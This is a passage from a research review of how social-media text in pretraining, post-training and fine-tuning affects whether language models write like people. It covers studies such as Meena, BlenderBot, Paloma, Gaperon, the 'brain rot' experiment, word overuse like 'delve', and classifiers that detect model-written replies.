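These studies don't show whether social-media text itself makes models sound human. Models that predicted such conversations better usually gave replies that people rated more highly. But all versions of Meena trained on the same dataset, and the different sizes of the Reddit model that Boyd and colleagues compared also shared one. The versions differed in size, architecture and length of training, any of which can make a model better at language in general. None of the studies isolated the effect of the text, for example by training a second Meena on 40 billion words of books and news, giving both models the same small amount of training on dialogue, and comparing them.

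Perplexity was also a less reliable guide to how human a chatbot sounds than it first seemed. BlenderBot's 9.4-billion-parameter model predicted Reddit text better than the smaller one (a perplexity of 12.2 against 13.3), but it sounded barely more human, and people preferred the smaller model in 56% of direct comparisons. Perplexity also doesn't reflect the effects of a repetition rule or a minimum length, both of which changed people's ratings a great deal.

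Some results suggest that these chatbots gained part of their skill from text outside social media. Boyd and colleagues trained one 355-million-parameter model from scratch on Reddit, and started another from a model pretrained on other text. The pretrained model reached a slightly lower perplexity on Reddit (18.92 against 19.10) after seeing less than a fifth as many Reddit examples. Zhang and colleagues found that starting from GPT-2 helped their smallest model most, while larger models trained only on Reddit performed about as well as those that started from GPT-2.

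*Poly-encoders* (2019), which did vary the source, provides some evidence on the other side. It pretrained one model on Reddit and another on a similar amount of text from books and Wikipedia. After fine-tuning, the Reddit model did better on all three dialogue tasks. However, these tasks involved picking the right reply from a list, and a model can do that without being able to write a suitable reply.

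Google's LaMDA and Meena allow a rougher comparison. Before fine-tuning, the largest LaMDA model averaged 65% for sensibleness and specificity, while basic Meena averaged 72% on the same conversations, even though LaMDA had about 50 times as many parameters. Only half of LaMDA's pretraining data was dialogue, compared with all of Meena's, which may have contributed to the gap. But the two teams also chose replies differently and collected their ratings at different times, which could also account for the seven-point difference. Thoppilan and colleagues say they chose LaMDA's mixture to make the model better at dialogue, but they report no test of other mixtures.

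These chatbots show that large amounts of social-media conversation, with the context intact, are enough to teach a model to reply plausibly, but not that such conversation is necessary or works better than other text for a model of the same size.

### What replaced them

Developers moved to general language models, which they pretrained on many kinds of text and then post-trained to be assistants. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) notes that general pretraining, as in GPT-3, had proved useful for dialogue too, and that suitable fine-tuning improved results significantly further. A company could therefore build one model that chatted, wrote code and answered questions, and had little reason to maintain another that only chatted.

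Roller and colleagues found it fairly easy to get BlenderBot to make factual errors, and it could process only 128 tokens of conversation at a time. Models trained on Reddit also picked up its users' rudeness. A classifier flagged as unsafe 17.8% of a small Reddit-only model's replies to Reddit comments, close to the 18.5% it flagged among real users' replies. Fine-tuning on the crowdworkers' dialogues cut the model's rate to 9.5%. Microsoft withheld DialoGPT's code for generating replies because of occasional toxic output.

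Social-media conversation remained in training data, as PaLM's mixture shows, but it became one of several kinds of text a general model learned from.

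## Pretraining experiments that vary the kind of text

The chatbot studies did not compare models that differed only in their pretraining text. To do this, a developer would pretrain two otherwise identical models, giving one complete social-media conversations for, say, a tenth of its text and the other edited prose instead. Both would then go through the same post-training. Human raters and a classifier would judge the models' replies to real posts, and the researchers would measure how much the replies varied. Running these tests before and after post-training would show whether any difference lasted.

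Ideally the developer would also train each model several times, because two runs on the same data never turn out exactly alike, but this takes a lot of computing time. Myntti and colleagues, who counted the forum and wiki text on the web, also trained small models on their sorted collection, and each one took almost 11,000 GPU hours. Researchers therefore tend to train a small model once and score it on automatic benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Some of the experiments below vary the text very carefully, but none tests whether the models sound like people on social media.

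### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each register. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and saw up to 100 billion tokens. The team chose a version of the web collection without duplicates but with little other cleaning, since heavier cleaning might have removed more of some registers than of others. The models then took nine multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects such as school science, physical common sense and social situations. These are some of the average scores:

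| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsorted web text | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Speech (interviews and speeches) | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Forum text did slightly worse than most of the informational registers, but better than news, which professionals write and edit. Opinion text did surprisingly well. It includes many personal, informal reviews and blogs, so these results don't show that informal writing in general lowers benchmark scores. The results are also hard to reconcile with the quality filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt, which gave lower scores to opinion pieces that used "I" or "you".

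In a second experiment, the team combined registers in equal shares, starting with three kinds of instructional and descriptive text and adding one more register each time:

| Mix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions and descriptions | 46.6% |
| … plus opinion | 47.5% |
| … plus narrative | 47.2% |
| … plus discussion forums | 46.4% |
| … plus speech | 46.5% |

Adding forum text lowered the score by 0.9 points, and adding speech after that made almost no difference. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so each addition reduced the share of every other kind of text. Adding forums, for example, reduced the share of opinion text from 20% to 17%. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that forum text may not harm a model, and may just be less useful for these benchmarks than the text it replaced.

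The drop also depends on how the benchmarks are averaged. One of the nine, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, and the main results count it as a single test. If each subject counts separately, adding forums raises the average from 32.0% to 32.5%. Neither change is strong evidence, because there was only one training run per mix.

Text extraction may have put forums at a further disadvantage. The collection's builders used Trafilatura, which Ma and colleagues found to be less accurate on forums than on most pages, so some forum discussions may have been missing posts. Myntti and colleagues checked their data by hand and found no sign that leftover clutter affected some registers more than others, but that check might not have revealed missing posts.

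The bigger problem is that the models never had to write anything on the benchmarks. Models trained on lyrics and poems scored worst, but Myntti and colleagues point out that none of the benchmarks measures poetic ability. Similarly, a model trained on forum posts would get no credit for being able to reply "i barely water it though" at the right moment. The benchmark on social situations comes closest to conversation, but it also consists of multiple-choice questions, and no model's score on it rose by more than about three points during training.

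### Taking social text out

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) came closest to comparing models pretrained with and without social text, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They sorted the Pile, an open corpus assembled from 22 sources, into nine groups, one of them called "Social". They pretrained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the whole corpus, then nine more, leaving out a different group each time. They then fine-tuned every model to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions from different fields.

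Removing the social sources raised the average score by 0.4, while removing books lowered it by 2.7 and removing Common Crawl lowered it by 4.8. Without social text, scores fell by 3.5 on common-sense questions and by 3.7 on questions about web text. But both scores fell no matter which of the nine groups was removed, so the model trained on the full corpus may just have done unusually well on those questions.

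The social group made up only 1.2% of the corpus, so a large effect would have been surprising. The experiment can't show what would happen with a much larger share, such as PaLM's 50% or Meena's 100%.

Longpre and colleagues measured how often the models wrote toxic text, which is one aspect of tone, but they did not measure style. Despite the reputation of online comments, removing social text made practically no difference: the model's overall toxicity score was 0.4 higher than that of the full model. Removing books lowered the score by 6.2. Books made up a larger part of the corpus (6.9%) than social text did, and an automatic classifier found more profanity and sexual content in them than in the corpus as a whole.

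Another of their experiments suggests that pretraining text can still affect a model after fine-tuning. They trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, fine-tuned them, and tested them on tasks that included labelling tweets from different years. On the two Twitter tasks, each year between the pretraining text and the test tweets lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.3, even when the models were fine-tuned on tweets from the same year as the test. A one-year mismatch in the fine-tuning data lowered the scores more, by 0.5 on one task and 4.9 on the other. The models only had to classify tweets, but if a similar pattern holds when models write, pretraining text would still affect their writing after fine-tuning, though less than the fine-tuning data does.

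### Predicting what people post

Perplexity on human posts is a closer measure of naturalness than a score on a science quiz. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) collected test texts from 546 domains, including the 100 busiest communities on Reddit, tweets in two varieties of American English, and posts from the fringe sites Gab and 4chan. They trained six models that differed only in their pretraining corpus, each with about a billion parameters and roughly 150 billion tokens of training text. They removed any training document that shared a paragraph with the test texts, apart from very short paragraphs and computer code.

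The three models trained only on Common Crawl text predicted most domains reasonably well and a few extremely badly, perhaps because a single set of cleaning rules had removed some kinds of language entirely. The models trained on the three corpora that added other sources, such as books, academic papers and code, performed more consistently across domains. This suggests that variety in the training data helps a model predict unusual registers, but it doesn't show that social text is responsible, since the corpora differ in many other ways.

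The Reddit comparison is also slightly unfair. Magnusson and colleagues took their Reddit test texts from a held-out part of Dolma, so the model trained on Dolma had seen other Reddit posts prepared in the same way. If the test posts went through Dolma's usual filters, they would also include few of the short comments that make up much of Reddit.

The way a text is prepared can affect perplexity more than the language in it. One of the models had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers in a collection that included their typesetting code, and 14 on similar papers in another collection. On social media, the models had high perplexity on Gab's short posts and lower perplexity on 4chan, where the test texts were long threads that gave the models more context. So perplexity is useful for comparing two models on the same posts, but not for comparing one model's results on two sites. Soldaini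 and colleagues compared models on the same texts when they used Paloma, alongside benchmarks, to test Dolma's thread formats.

Magnusson and colleagues also ranked their six models by how well they predicted the Reddit texts and by their scores on eight benchmarks. For six of the benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.23 and 0.20, where 0 means no relationship. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers warn against reading much into these figures. Still, the figures are not evidence that a corpus that lowers benchmark scores also makes a model worse at predicting Reddit.

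### When better writing comes with lower scores

Benchmark scores and writing quality diverged more clearly in a project at Inria, France's national computer science institute. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters. Many developers select web pages for educational value, which tends to favour the subjects that benchmarks cover. The Inria team instead selected pages for good, meaningful writing. A Llama model labelled 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, based on criteria such as clarity, coherence and grammar, and the team trained a small classifier to apply similar labels to billions more.

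To test the results, Gaperon's developers cut off stories, financial news, book summaries and scientific abstracts partway through and had several base models continue them. Another Llama model graded the continuations for grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, and chose the best. It chose Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model over similar models from other laboratories on both French collections, and rated it above Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 on the scientific abstracts. But on English benchmarks, the Gaperon model averaged 68%, against 77% for Llama 3.1 and 78% for OLMo 2.

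The team then continued training the model on text that included the benchmarks' test questions. Its average score on the English benchmarks rose from 68% to 74%, but its writing became somewhat worse.

These results are weaker evidence for choosing training text by its language than they appear. The models from other laboratories differed from Gaperon in much more than their filters, including how long they had trained. In a smaller test that changed only the training data, the team's most strictly filtered English text gave higher benchmark scores than unfiltered text, so the filter probably doesn't explain Gaperon's low scores. The grading may also have been biased, because one Llama model set the standard for the training text and a closely related one graded the results, partly on the same qualities.

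None of the test texts came from social media. Gaperon's filter would probably reject many casual posts because it favors clear explanations and correct grammar. Those qualities are good in a book summary, but a natural reply to a complaint, such as "ugh same", can lack both.

### The "brain rot" study

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether too much trivial online content can damage a language model. The title borrows a popular term for the supposed effects of such content on people. They used four post-trained models: Llama 3 8B and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They continued each model's pretraining on tweets, then trained it briefly on 5,000 instructions with example answers.

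They defined "junk" in two ways, and gave each definition its own control group of tweets:

| Definition | Junk tweets | Control tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes | Over 100 tokens, with none |
| Quality | Clickbait, conspiracy theories, boasting and other superficial content | Accurate, thoughtful or educational content |

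GPT-4o-mini sorted the tweets by quality, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time. Each training set contained 1.22 million tokens, because the researchers ran out of long tweets that people had ignored. They also mixed junk and control tweets in different proportions.

The best-known result concerns ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, which the models answered after a prompt to think step by step. As the share of high-engagement junk rose from 0% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, Llama's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 71.2%, 69.3%, 64.1% and finally 57.2%. The other models lost much less, and the quality definition had a smaller effect on all four:

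| Model | Engagement: all control → all junk | Quality: all control → all junk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1% → 57.2% | 76.6% → 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0% → 83.5% | 88.6% → 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1% → 31.4% | 41.3% → 41.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% → 86.4% | 90.4% → 89.7% |

With the quality definition, Llama's score stayed near 77% until the training set was entirely junk. Training on junk, especially high-engagement junk, also made Llama worse at finding information in long texts and more likely to follow harmful instructions, and its answers to a personality test suggested more narcissism and psychopathy.

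In the main experiment both groups of models trained on tweets, so it compares two kinds of Twitter text rather than Twitter with something else. The researchers addressed this by training Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text, and on tweets chosen at random:

| Llama's further training | Science questions with reasoning | Long texts | Risk from harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
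| Instructions only | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Random tweets lowered scores on the science questions no more than ordinary web text did. The model trained on junk scored 20 points below the original, and training Llama on web pages caused about half that drop. Much of the drop may therefore come from continuing to train a finished assistant on raw text of any kind. But random tweets were clearly worse than web text for understanding long passages, and popular tweets were the worst on every measure.

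Short texts might also teach a model to give short answers. After training on popular short tweets, Llama got 501 science questions wrong, and in 75% of those cases it gave no reasoning. The engagement definition combines length and popularity, so the researchers also trained models on tweets chosen by only one of the two. Training on short tweets led to a score 10.0 points lower than training on long ones, and training on popular tweets led to a score 16.6 points lower than training on unpopular ones. Length therefore explains part of the effect but probably not all of it. The popular short tweets were more negative than the control tweets and used "I" more often, but their vocabulary was about as varied. Xing and colleagues do not claim to know which of these differences matters.

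The damage was hard to repair. Even after the researchers increased the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, Llama scored 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions. Feedback from GPT-4o-mini on its mistakes brought the rate at which Llama skipped its reasoning back to about the original level. When Llama criticised its own answers, it skipped less reasoning but made even more errors overall.

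This experiment is very different from including social-media text in pretraining. Pretraining mixes tweets or Reddit posts with trillions of other tokens, and post-training comes afterward. This experiment trained models only on tweets, in three passes, after they had finished post-training. Dolma contains about 70,000 times as much Reddit text as the experiment's entire training set. The results are a good reason not to update an assistant on popular tweets alone, but they don't show that a modest share of social media in pretraining would do similar harm.

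Xing and colleagues did not test whether the models' writing became more or less natural, and it could have become more natural even as the benchmark scores fell. Few people on Twitter reason step by step before answering, so a model that stops doing so may sound more like them. Llama also became better at predicting tweets, which is weak evidence for this. Its perplexity on the tweets fell to about 9 when the researchers made larger adjustments to it at each step of training, compared with about 21 for much smaller adjustments. Some of that improvement was probably memorisation, since the model saw every tweet three times. The larger adjustments also lowered its scores on science questions by far the most.

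## How post-training changes the style, and whether fine-tuning on real posts restores it

Most people use models only after post-training, which can change the writing so much that the influence of the pretraining text is hard to see. A model trained on thousands of casual gardening threads may still write like a customer-service agent. Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, so researchers can compare the two versions. Other researchers have tried to restore a more human style by fine-tuning models on text written by people, with mixed results.

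### How example answers and ratings produce one voice

Post-training often begins by training the model to predict the next token of example answers. This is the same task as in pretraining, but the text is much less varied, especially if another model wrote it. *SCAR* (2024) reports that answers from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, tended to share a structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while answers from people varied more. GPT-3.5's answers were also predictable in content. For sorting algorithms, it gave textbook answers such as merge sort, while people occasionally suggested odd ones such as Stooge sort.

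Ratings can narrow the style further. Raters compare answers to the same question, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews several studies of this. Raters tend to favour answers that a base model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, so their ratings reward conventional wording. Developers also tend to combine everyone's ratings into a single score. If half the raters enjoy a sarcastic reply and half dislike it, it gets a middling score, and a bland reply that nobody minds can score higher.

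Some model families lose variety mostly while learning from examples, and others mostly while learning from ratings. In one of the studies that Skobelev and colleagues review, training on ratings made summaries less varied but didn't meaningfully change the variety of answers to general instructions.

The resulting voice is agreeable as well as formal, and researchers who want something else have to ask for it at length. For the Reddit experiment in *A Collective Turing Test of LLMs*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues told the model that it does not use Reddit to help others, need not reassure anyone and should not openly agree with people. They also asked for typos and for replies without a final full stop. Even with these instructions, people who used Reddit at least sometimes had an estimated 68% chance of picking out the real discussion when GPT-4o had written the other one, compared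 with 59% for people who rarely or never used Reddit. Raters who don't know a register well may therefore miss some of what makes a reply sound wrong.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Reinhart and colleagues had six models continue about 8,300 texts from six genres. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, each before and after post-training, along with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini. All four post-trained models used present participial clauses heavily, and they used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. There are four nominalizations in one sentence from the larger post-trained Llama, which described schemes that can "reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution, while also promoting sustainable consumption patterns". Someone on a forum would be more likely to write "it'd stop people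 cutting down so many trees". The base versions of Llama used both features at rates closer to people's.

Vocabulary changed in a similar way. The word "amidst" appeared in 27% of GPT-4o's texts, and the post-trained models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. Novelistic words like "tapestry" also spread into other genres, which suggests that post-training made the models' word choice depend less on a text's register.

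The larger models' writing was no more like people's. A classifier that had to tell whether a text came from a person or from one of the six models was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It mostly erred by confusing the larger and smaller versions of the same model. A simpler classifier that compared human texts with one model's texts at a time was about 75% accurate for the base Llama models and well over 90% accurate for the post-trained ones.

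The Llama comparison is good evidence about the cause because both versions of a model share the same pretraining, so the social-media text in it cannot explain a difference between them. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for GPT-4o, which has no public base version. The Llama comparison also shows only the combined effect of post-training, and cannot separate the effects of example answers, ratings and safety training.

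Other studies agree, with some complications. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarises results from the continuation benchmark by Milička and colleagues. Base models generally did better than post-trained ones, and models did better in English than in Czech, but each model had its own stylistic habits, so there was no single "AI language". *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that post-trained models wrote news with less varied grammar and vocabulary than people or base models. But its base models were older and came partly from different families, so post-training may not explain the whole difference.

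### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Readers have noticed that assistants overuse some words, above all "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT also overused. To test whether the words were simply common in the training data, they compared ChatGPT's output with research abstracts, news, and Wikipedia's articles and discussion pages, and found the words far more often in ChatGPT's output. The words were not especially common in any regional variety of English either, which counts against a popular theory that ChatGPT learned "delve" from Nigerian raters.

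They then tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 on abstracts written by people and on ChatGPT's rewrites of them. The base version was about equally uncertain when predicting either kind (1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's, where lower means less uncertain). The post-trained version was less uncertain about both, but particularly about ChatGPT's (1.05 and 0.89). This again suggests that post-training is responsible, although something other than the 21 words may have caused the difference. A rating experiment was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have become wary of abstracts that began by "delving" into something.

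In a more successful follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model complete 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained model used it 51.4 times. That increase of more than 8,000% is imprecise, since 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses in the base model's entire output. But the overall pattern was consistent. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than people did.

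To find out whether raters might have caused this, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair described the same study at about the same length, but one contained more of the words that post-training had made common. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in lower-income countries. After careless participants were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of these words.

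This is a very slight preference, but training can magnify it. Skobelev and colleagues give a formula for the result that training on ratings aims at:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward is a number for how much raters like a reply, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under the usual method of turning choices into rewards, a preference of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. If two replies were equally likely before training, the preferred one becomes exp(0.96), or about 2.6, times as likely as the other with β at 0.1, and about 120 times as likely with β at 0.02. Real training may stop well short of this, but even a weak preference among raters can produce a very noticeable habit.

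Juzek and Ward's evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The paired abstracts may also have differed in grammar or other aspects of style, and in pairs featuring "nuanced", raters chose the wordier style less than half the time (46.6%). Juzek and Ward also don't know whether raters like these words for their own sake or treat them as a sign of quality when skimming an unfamiliar text. If raters treat them as a sign of quality, they might favour different words when judging casual replies.

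### Measuring the distance from human writing

Counting features one at a time can miss unusual combinations. A text might have a normal number of questions and a normal number of long nouns, but people might rarely use so many of both together. Nieth and colleagues therefore describe each text by 67 numbers, one for each of Biber's features, and compare a whole set of human texts with a whole set of model texts. Their measure is called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD:

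MMD²(X, Y) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the human texts and y₁ to yₙ are the model's. The function k scores how similar two texts are, from 1 when their features are identical to nearly 0 when they are very different. The measure adds the average similarity among the human texts to the average similarity among the model's texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the model writes exactly as people do, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

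The measure also detects a lack of variety, which can make a set of texts distinguishable from human writing even if each text might pass for human. If a model writes the same typical text every time, its texts have a similarity of 1 to each other. With an average similarity of 0.5 among the human texts and 0.7 between the groups, the result is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.1.

Nieth and colleagues tested seven post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models wrote in five registers: spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, news, and stories from an online writing forum. Each prompt described a situation, such as the speakers and topic of a conversation, and the model had to work out what language suited it. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, models continued human texts instead. Nieth and colleagues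 compared 600 texts from each source, and also compared separate samples of human texts with each other to see how much they differed by chance.

In every register, every model differed from human writing by more than chance would explain. Two samples of human writing rarely differed by more than about 0.0025, and the models' differences from human writing were many times larger, especially in spoken conversation. The Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closest to people in conversation, stories and news. Apertus, with 70 billion, came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. Llama 3.3 also has 70 billion parameters but was never the closest, so size did not determine which model came closest. Models from the same family tended to resemble one another, even when their sizes were very different.

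The models' conversations were less "involved" than real ones, and in every register all seven models used longer words than people did. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. Rewording the conversation prompt changed the models' scores but not their ranking.

All seven models had been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the distance comes from post-training. Nieth and colleagues suggest that it contributes. They note that Apertus was post-trained on about 4 million examples and Llama 3.3 on more than 10 million, and that Apertus was closer to people in every register except conversation. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence. The study also left out social-media replies, which are much shorter than its 400-token texts.

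### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Pagan and colleagues used such replies in their classifier experiment. The real replies came from 250 users on X, 492 users of a political forum on Reddit and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky, with 20 replies from each user or group. Most of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the nine were base models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Apertus. The others were post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

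The first prompts included GPT-4o's description of the user's interests and manner, based on the user's earlier replies. The classifier's minimum accuracy of 85% comes from replies to these prompts. Replies from base models were generally the hardest to detect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8-billion one. Models imitated X users best and Reddit users worst.

The team built up the prompts in stages, starting from a plain request for a reply, to see what helped:

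| Addition | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Fell by about 2–6 points |
| The user's most relevant earlier posts | Fell by a further 2–10 points |
| Fine-tuning on the full set of training replies | Mixed: helped some post-trained models, hurt some base models |

Showing a model how someone writes worked better than describing it. With the best combination for each model, the classifier's accuracy on the base models was mostly between 75% and 85%. The post-trained models improved more, particularly from fine-tuning, but on the whole did not match the base models.

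Finally, each model wrote 20 replies to every post, and a second classifier picked the one that looked most human. This lowered the detector's accuracy to between 70% and 80%. Unusual numbers of hashtags and emojis mattered less on X, and average word length became the best clue on all three platforms. Emotional tone also still helped distinguish the models' replies from human ones.

As the replies became harder to detect, they moved further in meaning from what the real user had said. Pagan and colleagues measured this by comparing embeddings, with a higher score meaning a closer match. They also tried choosing the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply. These are the median scores:

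| Platform | First prompts | Most human-looking of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

They describe this as a fundamental trade-off between sounding human and matching the person's meaning, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The two methods chose the same candidate 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If the two qualities conflicted, the methods should agree less often than chance. The qualities seem nearly unrelated, so selecting for one does little to improve the other. A low score also doesn't by itself mean that a reply is unnatural, since two people answering the same post would often say different things.

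The study's only clean comparison is between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version was harder to detect, which extends the finding of Reinhart and colleagues to social-media replies. The two Mistral models show the same pattern, but they come from different releases (0.1 and 0.2), so they may differ in more than post-training.

### Where fine-tuning worked

The fine-tuning result is surprising because fine-tuning has greatly changed style elsewhere. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, including 20 sample passages. The writers, who were also expert judges of one another's work, strongly preferred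 the human imitations.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from the description. This reversed the experts' preferences. The experts now had an estimated 74% chance of choosing the model's passage as closer to the author's style, and a 58% chance of choosing it as better written. For 516 general readers, the figures were 80% and 70%. A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), also reports that expert readers' preferences reversed after fine-tuning.

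Pangram, the commercial detector, flagged 97% of the passages from the prompted models but only one of the 30 passages (3%) from the fine-tuned models, which produced one passage for each author. Clichés explained part of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' dislike of the prompted passages, but they no longer did so after fine-tuning. GPT-4o had already been post-trained, so fine-tuning can evidently overcome the assistant style, at least in literary prose.

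A team at Microsoft tried something closer to everyday typing. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, wanted a model that would imitate the people who use chatbots, who make typos, leave out details and put in little effort. They took 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT and reversed the usual training, so that the model learned to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The resulting models are called UserLM. The table gives their perplexity on users' messages from a separate collection, when the models also had a general description of what the user wanted:

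| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 36.3 |
| UserLM 8B | 7.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the base model predicted users' messages slightly worse than the post-trained one, perhaps because it had little training on the chat format. After fine-tuning, though, UserLM models that started from a base model had lower perplexity than those that started from a post-trained one. UserLM's opening messages were also about as varied in wording as real users' (94.6% against 94.0% on the team's measure), while GPT-4o scored 74.4% when it played the user.

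Skobelev and colleagues studied how much text it takes to restore variety. They measure variety using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible answer. If people divide equally among three answers, their collision probability is 1/3. If a model gives those answers with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, its collision probability is 0.66. The ratio of the model's figure to the human figure is about 2, which means the model's answers have about half the effective variety of people's answers.

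They fine-tuned four small post-trained models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fewer examples could move a model away from the human level. The fourth model started close to that level, but its ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before it fell again. In a second experiment, on computer programs, two of the models were initially more varied than people, and fine-tuning also moved them towards the human level.

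The team also proved that the variety must eventually come right if the model predicts people well enough:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

C is the collision probability, p stands for people and q for the model. KL measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than a perfect model would. As KL approaches zero, the difference in variety between people and the model must too. For social-media replies, this limit is weak until the model is almost perfect. If two people would write identical replies 0.1% of the time, a KL of 0.01 still allows the model to repeat itself 10.1% of the time. Survey answers come from a short list, so the figure of 3,000 examples probably doesn't apply to posts.

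### Rewarding replies that would earn karma

If ratings helped create the assistant voice, a developer could also keep training on ratings but take them from different people. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit votes. They trained a small Llama model on about 360,000 comments, each with its post, the comment it answered and some competing replies. The model learned to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as many points as the comment above it, and was right 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward for training six other models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families.

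Each model went through this training twice, once with ordinary chatbot conversations as prompts and once with Reddit discussions. Scores on a humour test rose slightly for all six models, with the largest gain from 0.498 to 0.527. All the scores stayed close to 0.5, so the models remained poor at the test. Training with chatbot prompts made five of the six models better at recognising the sentiment of a text, and made most of them less toxic. Training with Reddit prompts had inconsistent effects on both.

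On a test of common misconceptions, all six of Scott and Roberts's models got worse after training with chatbot prompts, but the three Pythia models improved after training with Reddit prompts. These results only partly support their report that truthfulness fell throughout. They suggest that Reddit users reward popular claims over accurate ones.

They did not test whether the models' replies sounded more natural, and karma is an imperfect measure of that. Comments earn karma when many strangers enjoy them, so an ordinary "thanks, that worked" might get a single vote even though it is what a person would write. Karma also depends on things other than the writing. When Scott and Roberts gave the reward model each comment's community and the time it was posted, its predictions improved by 3–4%. But a Falcon model trained with this better predictor did worse at humour and became more toxic than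 before. The predictor had probably learned which communities and hours bring more votes, which does not help a model choose its words.

### Why the results disagree

The studies of fine-tuning differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | Starting models | Fine-tuning text | What the model wrote | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagan and colleagues | Base and post-trained | Social-media replies | One sentence | A classifier trained on the models' replies |
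| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Post-trained | One author's complete works | Up to 450 words | Readers' choices, ready-made detectors |
| Naous and colleagues | Base | 343,951 chatbot conversations | Users' messages | Perplexity, variety of wording |
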